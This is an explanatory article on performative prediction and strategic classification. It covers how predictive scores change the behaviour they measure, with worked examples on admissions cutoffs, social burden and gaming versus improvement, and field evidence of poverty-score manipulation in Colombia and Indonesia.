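# AI systems that change the behaviour they score, and how to specify their objectives

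## What does it mean for a score to change what it scores?

A predictive score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of something nobody yet knows about a person or case, such as whether a borrower will repay, a pupil will graduate, or a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Banks, schools, hospitals and governments use these scores to decide whom to lend to, help or investigate. Those decisions, and people's reactions to them, can alter the facts that the scores estimate. Computer scientists call this effect performativity, and they use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that influences the outcomes or data it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes speech that performs an act, as saying "I apologise"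 makes an apology.

Suppose a public office that pays benefits to people on low incomes receives 20,000 claims a year and has the staff to investigate 1,000 of them. It uses a model to score every claim for likely error, and investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores. The model uses features, which are recorded facts about a person, such as declared income, household size and the number of forms that arrived late. It learns to predict a label, the recorded outcome, which here is an investigator's finding on whether a past claim contained an error. A loss measures how wrong each prediction was. For a claim that turned out to be correct, the loss is large if the model put the chance of error at 90% and small if it put it at 5%. Training is the search for the version of the model with the smallest average loss on past claims. The quantity that training minimises, here the average loss, is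 the model's objective. Deployment begins when the office uses the scores on new claims.

The usual theory of machine learning treats the source of the data as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examines this assumption. It is safe in astronomy, because forecasting an eclipse does not affect the moon. *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a tutorial by Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), opens by contrasting such forecasts with predictions that can change what they predict. Once the benefits office deploys the model, the scores can affect the claims, the errors and the records of errors.

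### Four channels

The most familiar way for a score to change what it scores is for the people being scored to adapt to it. Claimants who hear that late forms attract investigators will start to send their forms on time. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that learns that a model of pupils' success counts the books in the home, and buys some. Researchers call this gaming if nobody reads the books, because the feature has changed but the child's prospects have not. If the child reads them, the change is an improvement. In both cases, the link between books and success that the model found in older data may no longer hold.

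Officials can also change the outcome by acting on a score, while every feature stays the same. Some school districts in the United States predict each pupil's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on those with low chances. These districts want the prediction to affect the result. The benefits office does something similar if a caseworker sees a high score, phones the claimant and corrects the form before any money is paid.

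A score can also determine which outcomes are observed. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores never learns whether the others would have repaid, so its later training data contain only approved loans. This can distort later scores even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose the benefits office serves two districts with 10,000 claims each, and 5% of claims in both contain errors. The model happens to score the northern district higher, so investigators check 900 claims there and 100 in the south. They find errors at the same 5% rate, 45 in the north and 5 in the south. If the office records every unchecked claim as correct, the north appears to have nine times as many errors. A model trained on those records will again score the north higher, and investigators will again focus there. Training only on checked claims avoids this mistake, but the office will know much less about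 the south.

The remaining channel is human judgement. Many labels are somebody's opinion, and the system can influence that opinion before it is recorded. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give the example of automatic house valuations on property websites. Buyers and sellers base their expectations on the estimate, and those expectations affect the sale price. If the website then trains its model on sale prices, the model learns partly from its own earlier estimates. An investigator who sees a score of 95% before opening a file might read an ambiguous payslip as an error, and that verdict would become a label.

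Fybish and Susnjak (2025) divide the field more finely. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, they describe six kinds of feedback loop and note that several can operate in the same system. For example, if recorded errors fall by a third in the year after deployment, claimants may be filling in forms more carefully, caseworkers may be correcting mistakes earlier, or investigators may be looking in the wrong places. The total alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

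### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-negating if making it lowers that chance. The usual example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet and leads the applicant to default. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the bank may even have underestimated the risk, because it made its estimate before raising the rate. They suggest that the bank could predict default separately for each interest rate it might charge. They consider adaptation, in which customers rearrange their finances to suit the model, harder to fix because it undoes the correlations the model relies on.

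Navigation software is an example of the self-negating kind. After a concert, when an accident has partly blocked the main road, the software recommends a country lane as the fastest way home. Enough drivers take the advice to fill the lane, so it is no longer the fastest route. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) links the direction of such effects to what people do when they expect a crowd. Drivers are "hermits", who avoid whatever they expect others to choose. Depositors in a bank run are "trackers", who withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same.

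Checking a model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes may reward a harmful prediction and penalise a useful one, as two hospital examples from Fybish and Susnjak show. In the first, a model predicts that a patient is very likely to die, the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct, but there is no way to tell from the record whether the patient would have lived with treatment. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, the staff arrange follow-up visits, and the patient stays well. That prediction counts as wrong, even though it had the effect the hospital wanted.

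### Forecasts that affect events

The problem is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that disturbed the result. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will wait there, so Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning continues without end.

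A formal reply came in 1954. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered prices and distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people can read and react to. All three asked whether a public prediction could allow for the reaction it causes and still come true.

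They found that a public forecast can come true even if it affects the outcome, provided that the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let R be the rule that gives the outcome for each forecast, so that y = R(ŷ). A forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph of R, with forecasts on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical, these correct forecasts are where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

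In an invented election, a candidate would win 52% of the vote if no one published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 51% and the pollster looks wrong. If the pollster publishes 51⅓%, the candidate loses two thirds of a point and gets 51⅓%, as forecast.

To find that number, as Palacio-Vera observes, the forecaster must know the whole rule R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct forecast even though one exists. For elections, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically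 correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) nonetheless restated the original conclusion in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would, in principle, have been correct.

The economists considered one central forecast of one total, such as a price or a vote share. A machine learning model that scores people makes a separate prediction for each person, and both the features and the labels can change in response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that the model may be too simple to predict perfectly even if its predictions were kept secret. The later theory therefore replaces the curve R with a rule that gives all the data that would result from each model an organisation might deploy.

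### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, was one of three writers in the 1970s who described what happens when governments rely on statistics to control things. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had broken down most. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), he called this a throwaway line based on limited observation, and credited the more famous wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. Steele (1999)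 stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that the equations in a model of the economy summarise the decisions of people doing their best in given circumstances. When a new policy changes those circumstances, people decide differently and the equations change. So a model fitted under the old policy cannot be used to compare new ones, even if it forecasts the next few months well. One of Lucas's examples is inflation. Producers who see their own prices rise may mistake this for extra demand and produce more, so past data show output rising with inflation. If a government tries to exploit this pattern with permanently higher inflation, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

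In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1979), writing about social programmes, argued that the more heavily decision-makers use a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell treated these as separate harms, and both occurred where police forces were judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed, which made the crime statistics false and the sentences unjust.

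Performativity covers these cases and also cases with no target and no manipulation. The drivers who fill the country lane want to get home, not to fool the navigation software. The borrower who defaults under a higher rate has not manipulated the score and may not know it exists. When a bank never sees how rejected applicants would have fared, the gap in its data arises without any reaction from them. Goodhart considered officials as well as the people they regulate. He noted that authorities with a target may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation, to claim success, but this still assumes that somebody has a reason to make a number look good.

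Goodhart's law concerns relationships that collapse, which eventually makes forecasts less accurate. A self-fulfilling prediction can instead make a relationship stronger, so an analyst who watches only for falling accuracy would miss the effect. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic cite the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who concluded in 2003 that the theory of option pricing succeeded because it pushed the market to conform to its predictions, not because it described price patterns that already existed.

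### Accuracy as an objective

Specifying an objective means turning what people want from a system into a quantity for it to maximise or minimise. "Be accurate" is easy to specify for predictions of eclipses, because the predictions don't affect them, but it becomes ambiguous when a prediction helps determine the outcome.

Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of defaulting on a cheap loan and a 20% chance of defaulting on an expensive one, and a bank offers the cheap loan to anyone with a forecast below 10%. Forecasts of 5% and 20% would both be correct, because the first leads to the cheap loan and the second to the expensive one. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose between them, although the applicant would prefer the cheap loan. The 5% forecast has a lower average loss, but only because its outcome is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accordingly say that a predictor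 can do well by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards outcomes on which the loss is lower.

In other cases no forecast is accurate. A school gives a tutor to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%. One pupil has a 50% chance without a tutor and an 80% chance with one. Any prediction below 60% gets the pupil a tutor, which makes the true chance 80%, and any prediction of 60% or more leaves the pupil without one, which makes the true chance 50%. The 1954 argument does not help, because the outcome jumps at the school's cut-off. Such cut-offs are common wherever an institution has a limited number of tutors, loans or investigators to allocate.

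The school could ask for two predictions for each pupil, one with a tutor and one without, and both could be right. This is a sensible fix when the institution's own decision is the only thing that changes the outcome, and when it has some way of learning what each decision would cause. The school must still decide which pupils should have tutors, and it can't get that answer from a measure of predictive error. The benefits office has the same problem. When its caseworker phones a claimant and corrects the form, the office avoids a wrong payment, but the model that flagged the claim is scored as having made a mistake.

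## How do people respond when a score decides what they get?

A school that predicts each pupil's result with and without a tutor has allowed for the effect of its own decision, but not for pupils and parents who know how the score works and change the features it uses. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers (rules that sort people into groups such as "accept" and "reject") whose subjects spend effort or money changing their features to get a better decision. Most of the field builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions and that regulations sometimes require openness, so they wanted rules that would stay accurate even when people knew them.

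### The institution moves first

The model is a game with two moves. The institution knows what it costs people to change their features, and it begins by publishing a rule f. Each person then looks at the rule and may change their features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). The person chooses

Δ(x) = argmax over y of [ f(y) − c(x, y) ],

which means the features y that give the largest value of the decision minus the cost of getting there. This choice is the person's best response. People whom the rule already accepts change nothing, and neither do people for whom acceptance would cost more than it is worth.

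The institution wants its decisions to match the correct ones, h(x), which depend on people's original features, so it looks for the rule f with the highest probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move, a follower responds, and the leader can predict the response.

Suppose a college admits applicants based on a score. An applicant's true score is the one they would have if they did nothing special to raise it. True scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants with a true score of 50 or more are qualified. A place is worth 10 units of effort to each applicant, and raising a score by one point takes 1 unit and makes nobody better qualified. Applicants who would exactly break even choose to raise their scores.

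If the college sets the cutoff at 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets in, because admission is worth raising a score by up to 10 points. If the college anticipates this and sets the cutoff at 60, all the qualified applicants get in and nobody else does. For an applicant with a true score of 50, it is just worth adding the 10 points needed, while an applicant with 49 would have to add 11, which is more than admission is worth. But applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 now have to add 5 points on average, even though they were already qualified. The total burden is the same under both cutoffs, but raising the cutoff shifts it from unqualified applicants with true scores in the 40s to qualified applicants with true scores in the 50s.

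With many features, the same idea works if costs are "separable", meaning that each set of features has a cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference, as when someone buys 50 extra books. Everyone who adapts will choose the least costly features that the rule accepts, so only that cost matters, and the institution can accept everyone whose features cost at least that much. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal cutoff from past data. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

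*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other has no cost in at least one direction. An applicant with good references and no diploma would incur a cost to look like one with a diploma and no references, and vice versa. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, even if the institution knows the correct decision for every person, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from this result and treats strategic classification as one case of performative prediction.

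### What qualified people pay

The original model scores a rule only by its accuracy. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) adds a measure called "social burden", which is the least that a qualified person must spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. With the cutoff at 60, a fifth of the college's qualified applicants are below it and need to spend 5 on average, so the social burden is 1.

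| Cutoff | True scores that get in | Unqualified people admitted, as a share of all applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and above | 10% | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and above | 5% | 0.25 |
| 60 | 50 and above | 0% | 1 |

Removing the first half of the mistakes adds 0.25 to the burden, and removing the second half adds 0.75, because each rise in the cutoff burdens more qualified people and adds to the burden of those already affected.

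Milli and colleagues proved that this kind of trade-off is general if it always takes more effort to reach features associated with a higher chance of being qualified, and none to move to features associated with a lower chance. The naive cutoff is the one that would be best if nobody adapted. Once people have adapted, any rule that is more accurate than the naive cutoff also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg cutoff, 60 in the example, has the highest accuracy and the highest burden of all the cutoffs worth considering.

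They argue that institutions should often choose something in between. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason for a low cutoff, but an aid organisation with a limited budget can't ignore gaming either. An institution may end up in between anyway if it only reacts to the applicants it sees. In the college example, with a cutoff of 55, the applicants who raised their scores to exactly 55 started out between 45 and 55. Half of them are qualified, so the college would gain nothing by turning them away. Any cutoff from 55 to 60 is stable in this sense (a Nash equilibrium). Repeatedly retraining a model on the people it has already influenced raises the same question of where the process settles.

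### Unequal costs

Now suppose that each point takes one group of applicants 2 units of effort, perhaps because they have less free time or no money for a tutor. They can gain at most five points before the effort outweighs the value of a place. With the cutoff at 60, qualified members of this group who start between 50 and 55 can't reach it, although they are just as qualified as applicants from the other group who get in.

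The social burden on the disadvantaged group is 2, twice that on the other group. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a different measure, the effort that qualified people actually put in. By that measure, the disadvantaged group's burden is only 0.5, half that of the other group, because the applicants who give up put in no effort. This measure is therefore a poor guide to who is harmed here.

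Milli and colleagues showed that raising the cutoff can widen the gap between groups even if everyone faces the same costs. They used 301,536 FICO scores, which American lenders use to predict repayment. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff burdens creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers. The scores and repayments are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed that raising a score costs a fixed amount per point.

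If the college must use one cutoff for everybody, it will make mistakes. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved that these mistakes always favour the group that can raise its scores more easily. The perfect cutoff is 60 for the college's first group and 55 for the second, and a shared cutoff outside that range only adds errors. At 57, for instance, the college admits unqualified people between 47 and 50 from the first group and rejects qualified people between 50 and 52 from the second. Together these mistakes cover five points of the scale, as they would at any cutoff from 55 to 60. If the groups are the same size, a college that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of these cutoffs, but the choice affects which applicants get in.

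Hu and colleagues found that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs of raising their scores, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In their main example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the disadvantaged group qualifies at 0.3. Without a subsidy, the institution's best cutoff is about 0.398, which classifies everyone in that group correctly. If the institution can offer a subsidy, its best plan is to pay about 44% of the group's costs and raise the cutoff to about 0.546. This shuts out some qualified members of the group, and those who still have to raise their scores to get in pay more than before, even with the subsidy. The advantaged group also pays more and some of its members lose places, so only the institution gains. They add that this does not always happen, and that an institution can prevent it by not making its rule stricter when it introduces the subsidy.

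*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) gets a more hopeful result by instead subsidising "recourse", meaning genuine changes that would reverse a rejection. The subsidy lowers the cost of these changes but not the cost of manipulation. For a given choice of which features to reveal, larger subsidies then make the institution better off and shrink the difference in costs between groups towards zero.

### Gaming and improvement

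Everyone who raises their score in the college example is gaming, because their score changes but their qualifications do not. With the cutoff at 60, everyone who games is qualified, and the college has made gaming a condition of entry for honest applicants. Similarly, Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy people open extra credit lines to raise their credit scores.

A rule can also encourage people to become better qualified. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when this is possible. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework but cannot see how students spend their time. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour spent copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test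 counts, students will cheat. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so students will study. With these numbers, studying is best when the test makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade.

The student chooses to study because getting the same marks without studying would take longer. Replacing an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could persuade a rational student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. They also proved that if any scheme that rewards higher marks can produce a certain mix of efforts, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

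Some responses are neither cheating nor self-improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argued that if a child-protection risk score counts a family's use of public services, it could lead families to avoid food stamps and public housing.

The teacher in this model knows exactly how each kind of effort affects each mark. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask what happens without such knowledge. They imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, because past contributors have been better engineers. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may be more likely to contribute. The company's records could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions will produce better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

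The improvement that a rule causes can be defined as the average quality of people after they respond to it, minus the average before. If this difference is positive, the rule is said to encourage improvement; otherwise, it is said to encourage gaming. Because the definition uses averages, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many individuals game it.

Their central result is that anyone who could reliably design rules that encourage improvement could also work out which variables cause which. For example, contributions and skill might be directly linked, with people able to change only their contributions. If the designer can find a rule that raises skill, contributions affect skill. If no such rule exists, skill must affect contributions. Repeating this test for every linked pair reveals the direction of each link, which generally can't be learned from past data alone.

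Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage people to improve a quality even if it isn't based only on features that cause that quality. For example, an exam mark does not cause knowledge, but a rule based on exam marks will still make pupils learn if learning is the easiest way to get a good mark. What a rule encourages therefore depends on how much effort each way of raising the score takes, as well as on what causes the quality.

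Miller and colleagues leave open the possibility of designing such rules, since experiments can reveal causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes how later researchers obtained the causal knowledge they need. Some repeatedly change the rule and observe the results, and others use published rules as a source of experimental variation. These methods predict quantities but do not cover decisions to accept or reject.

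Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, instead assume the causal link, so that people who raise their features become as likely to be qualified as people who started with those features. With only one feature, the most accurate cutoff then lies between the naive cutoff and the one that treats every change as gaming. The assumption is reasonable for a course that teaches something, but would be wrong for books that nobody reads.

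In the college example, suppose that each extra point now reflects real learning, and that anyone who reaches 50 becomes qualified. Any cutoff from 50 to 60 then produces no mistakes. But a cutoff of 50 leads everyone scoring in the 40s to become qualified, while a cutoff of 60 adds no qualified people. A college that looks only at accuracy will not notice this difference.

Even the cutoff of 50 doesn't help an applicant at 35, who would have to gain 15 points to reach it. In the doctoral thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) studies how to set several targets so that more people have one within reach.

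### What people know and how they decide

The model assumes that everybody knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption. The institution keeps the rule secret, and people have to estimate it, for example from other people's features and results. In the college example, a qualified applicant with a score of 54 who believes that the cutoff is 50 will do nothing and be rejected. Another applicant with the same score, but with a friend who got in last year, may know that the cutoff is higher. Secrecy therefore adds an inequality between insiders and outsiders, which is one reason Kleinberg and Raghavan give for not relying on it.

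Knowledge of how to game a score also spreads over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that an institution could start with the naive cutoff and raise it gradually as people learn.

Costs are at least as hard to know. The college could choose 60 only because it knew a point costs 1 and a place is worth 10. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the institution knows neither people's true features nor their costs, which can vary between people. It has to learn from how people behave as they arrive one by one. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* allows people to value the outcome differently. If a place is worth only 4 to some applicants, a cutoff of 60 loses those between 50 and 56. Applicants can also be wrong about their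 own costs. Someone who wrongly thinks a point costs 2 will act as if it does and give up too early.

The remaining assumption is that people rationally weigh what they gain against what they give up. Milli and colleagues doubted this, and defined social burden so that it does not depend on what people actually do. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption with three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

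These biases can make a rule too strict or too lenient. If applicants feel every cost as twice what it is, they will raise their scores by at most five points, and a cutoff of 60 will reject qualified people between 50 and 55 in every group. If nobody adapts at all, the same cutoff wrongly rejects a tenth of all applicants, as many mistakes as the naive cutoff makes when everyone games it. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. The opposite error, under-defence, occurs if fear of rejection makes people willing to spend 15 on a place worth 10, because unqualified applicants from 45 up will then get past the cutoff of 60.

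Lv and colleagues train classifiers that allow for these biases. To set such a classifier correctly, an institution would need to know how strong the biases are among the people it scores. The theory cannot supply that number, so it has to come from measurements of how people respond, such as those used to develop a strategy-robust rule that researchers tried out in Kenya.

### Repeated tests and random decisions

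People will game a single test if that takes less effort than improving. A series of tests can make improving the easier option, because skill lasts and a trick has to be repeated. Suppose a student must be ten points better than at the start to pass each test. Faking the ten points takes 10 units of effort every time. Learning takes 2 units a point, and between tests the student forgets a tenth of what they have learned. After two tests, faking has taken 20 units and learning 22. After three, faking has taken 30 and learning 24.

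*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of such tests, each harder than the last and with a larger reward. At each level the classifier can promote a person, demote them, or make no decision if its confidence is too low. Huang and colleagues compare people who never game with people who never improve, and find that those who never game do better in the long run if the difficulty rises in small enough steps. If the steps are badly spaced, gaming is the better strategy and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels. People who never game must also accept a worse result now for a better one later, which the biased decision-makers of Lv and colleagues might not do.

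An institution can also make its decisions partly random, as *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* examines. Suppose the college replaces its cutoff with a lottery in which the chance of a place rises evenly from 0% at a score of 44 to 100% at 56. Each extra point then improves an applicant's chances by about 8 percentage points, which is worth 0.83 but costs 1, so nobody spends anything on raising their score. The college makes the wrong decision for 3% of applicants, compared with 5% under a cutoff of 55. But two people with a score of 52 may get different answers, and it would be hard to explain why to the one who was rejected.

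Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study institutions that learn as people arrive and draw a rule at random for each person. These institutions do better if they reveal each draw before the person responds than if they keep it secret until afterwards. If people know only the odds, mistakes can continue at a constant rate for ever, as they do in the college's lottery, where a fixed cutoff of 60 would have made none. If the institution reveals each draw, its extra mistakes compared with the best fixed rule can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of people, as they can when nobody adapts, so the number of extra mistakes per person falls towards zero.

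When one of the available rules would make no mistakes, drawing at random can reduce the errors made while finding it, but only early on. After enough people have arrived, the minimum number of mistakes proved for non-random methods also applies to random ones.

In this setting, Hutton and colleagues propose algorithms that occasionally, at random times, accept whoever comes next. Someone who knows they will be accepted has no reason to change their features, so the institution sees their true ones. The drawback is that it has to accept some people who do not qualify.

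## How much do scored people adapt in practice?

In theory, people change their features when a better decision is worth more to them than the effort and expense of changing. Only field research can show how many people do this in a real programme and how much it harms the scores. Some of the best evidence comes from poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia, and from an app that paid phone users in Kenya.

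Where most people work informally and pay no tax, a government cannot look up incomes to find out who is poor. Many governments instead use a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from visible facts such as housing and possessions. Interviewers go door to door with a questionnaire, a formula turns the answers into a score, and families on the poorer side of a cutoff qualify for benefits. A family with a television therefore has a reason to hide it, and an official who wants the family's votes has a reason to leave it off the form.

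### Colombia

In the early 1990s, Colombia introduced a score called SISBEN, short for the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection". It ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100, and combined answers about housing, utilities, education and household members. Unlike a pure proxy means test, it also counted reported income. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, the largest programme to use the score. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

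Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. If nobody tampers with a score like this, the number of people should change gradually from one value to the next, and be roughly equal just above and just below the cutoff. Until 1997, the records showed no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials learned the formula from a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over time.

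Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. The formula itself might have produced more scores below 47 than above it, but they worked through its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47. A recession in 1999 might have made people poorer, so they applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, and again found no jump.

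Neither a recession nor better targeting of poor people would explain why an edge appeared at exactly 47 just after officials learned the formula, because either would have lowered scores across the whole range. The interviews also give little sign that municipalities got better at finding poor people. The balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, and the municipalities that held interviews later were no poorer than those that held them earlier.

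To find out who had changed the records, Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most of the results agreed with the recorded scores, so in most places nobody had simply typed in a lower score, and any tampering must have been in the answers. They then looked for families with the same results on all four parts of the score as another family in the same municipality and month. In the places and months with the most matches, they identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

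One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person appeared on all the records. Families copying their neighbours could not have produced these records, and interviewers selling answers could hardly have produced them without a supervisor noticing.

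Camacho and Conover attribute much of the manipulation to local politics. Before officials had the formula, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and the number of interviews peaked around mayoral elections. Once officials knew the formula, they could offer voters a qualifying score instead. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) call timing interviews around elections strategic and offering qualifying scores corrupt.

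If politicians were buying votes, they should have cheated most where a few votes could decide the election. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close. In the six months before an election, an increase of one standard deviation in political competition was associated with a jump 0.18 standard deviations larger. There was no such link in two comparison periods further from an election. The jump was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which could mean that scrutiny discourages cheating. That evidence is weaker, because these places may have differed in other ways.

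Some claimants may still have lied. There were stories of families hiding possessions, and even borrowing and lending children. But individual lies would not explain why the jump appeared when it did or why it was exactly at the cutoff.

The 2010 version roughly estimates that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. It puts the financial impact at about 7% of the health and social security budget. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites the published article for the same 7%. The estimate relies on household surveys to infer what honest scores would have been. It doesn't measure waste, because Camacho and Conover accept that some people whose scores were lowered may have needed help.

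In 2003 Colombia began a second round with new questions, a secret formula and limits on interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover note that Bottia, Cardona and Medina documented manipulation by individuals in this round too. A secret formula makes it harder to aim for a score just under the cutoff, but anyone can guess that owning less will lower the score.

### Indonesia

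People who make that guess might hide a possession or not buy it at all. Not buying it is more worrying, because a family that goes without a phone, livestock or a decent toilet is worse off. When England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth, householders boarded them up. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, investigated whether poverty scores have a similar effect in Indonesia. They cite an estimate that if households fully understood the Indonesian formula, it would act like a 15% tax on consumption, because people who owned more would lose benefits.

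The government surveys poorer households every three or four years to decide who gets benefits. For the 2015 census, which covered 25 million households, Banerjee and colleagues had two questions added to the form, with topics that varied at random between the country's 34 provinces. The first was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and the second was about either SIM cards or modern toilets. The forms were therefore equally long everywhere, and any later difference between the groups of provinces would be due to the questions or to chance.

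The final formula ignored the new questions, but households did not know that. At meetings in each village and urban neighbourhood, the government had explained that the census would help decide who got benefits. Most questions also stayed the same from one census to the next, so families could expect the television question to be asked again.

About six months later, Banerjee and colleagues looked at a separate national survey of nearly 300,000 households. About 11% of households reported owning a flat-screen television. In provinces where the census had included the television question, the share was 1.7 percentage points lower than elsewhere, a relative difference of about 15%. A year later, the difference was not detectable. The questions about SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect in either year.

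Sales figures show whether families had stopped buying televisions or had only stopped reporting them. Because people already had most of the televisions they owned, sales would have had to fall by 61% to reduce ownership by 15% in about six months. Banerjee and colleagues obtained monthly figures from a firm whose data covered 85% to 90% of the market, and found no fall. Their preferred analysis could rule out a drop of more than about 4%. They conclude that false answers account for at least 96% of the fall in reported ownership.

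Hiding a television is easy for a family, but it makes the data less accurate. The survey in which ownership fell was not used to decide who got benefits, but the government does use it to calculate poverty rates. People who try to look poor to get benefits can therefore make the whole country look poorer in the official statistics.

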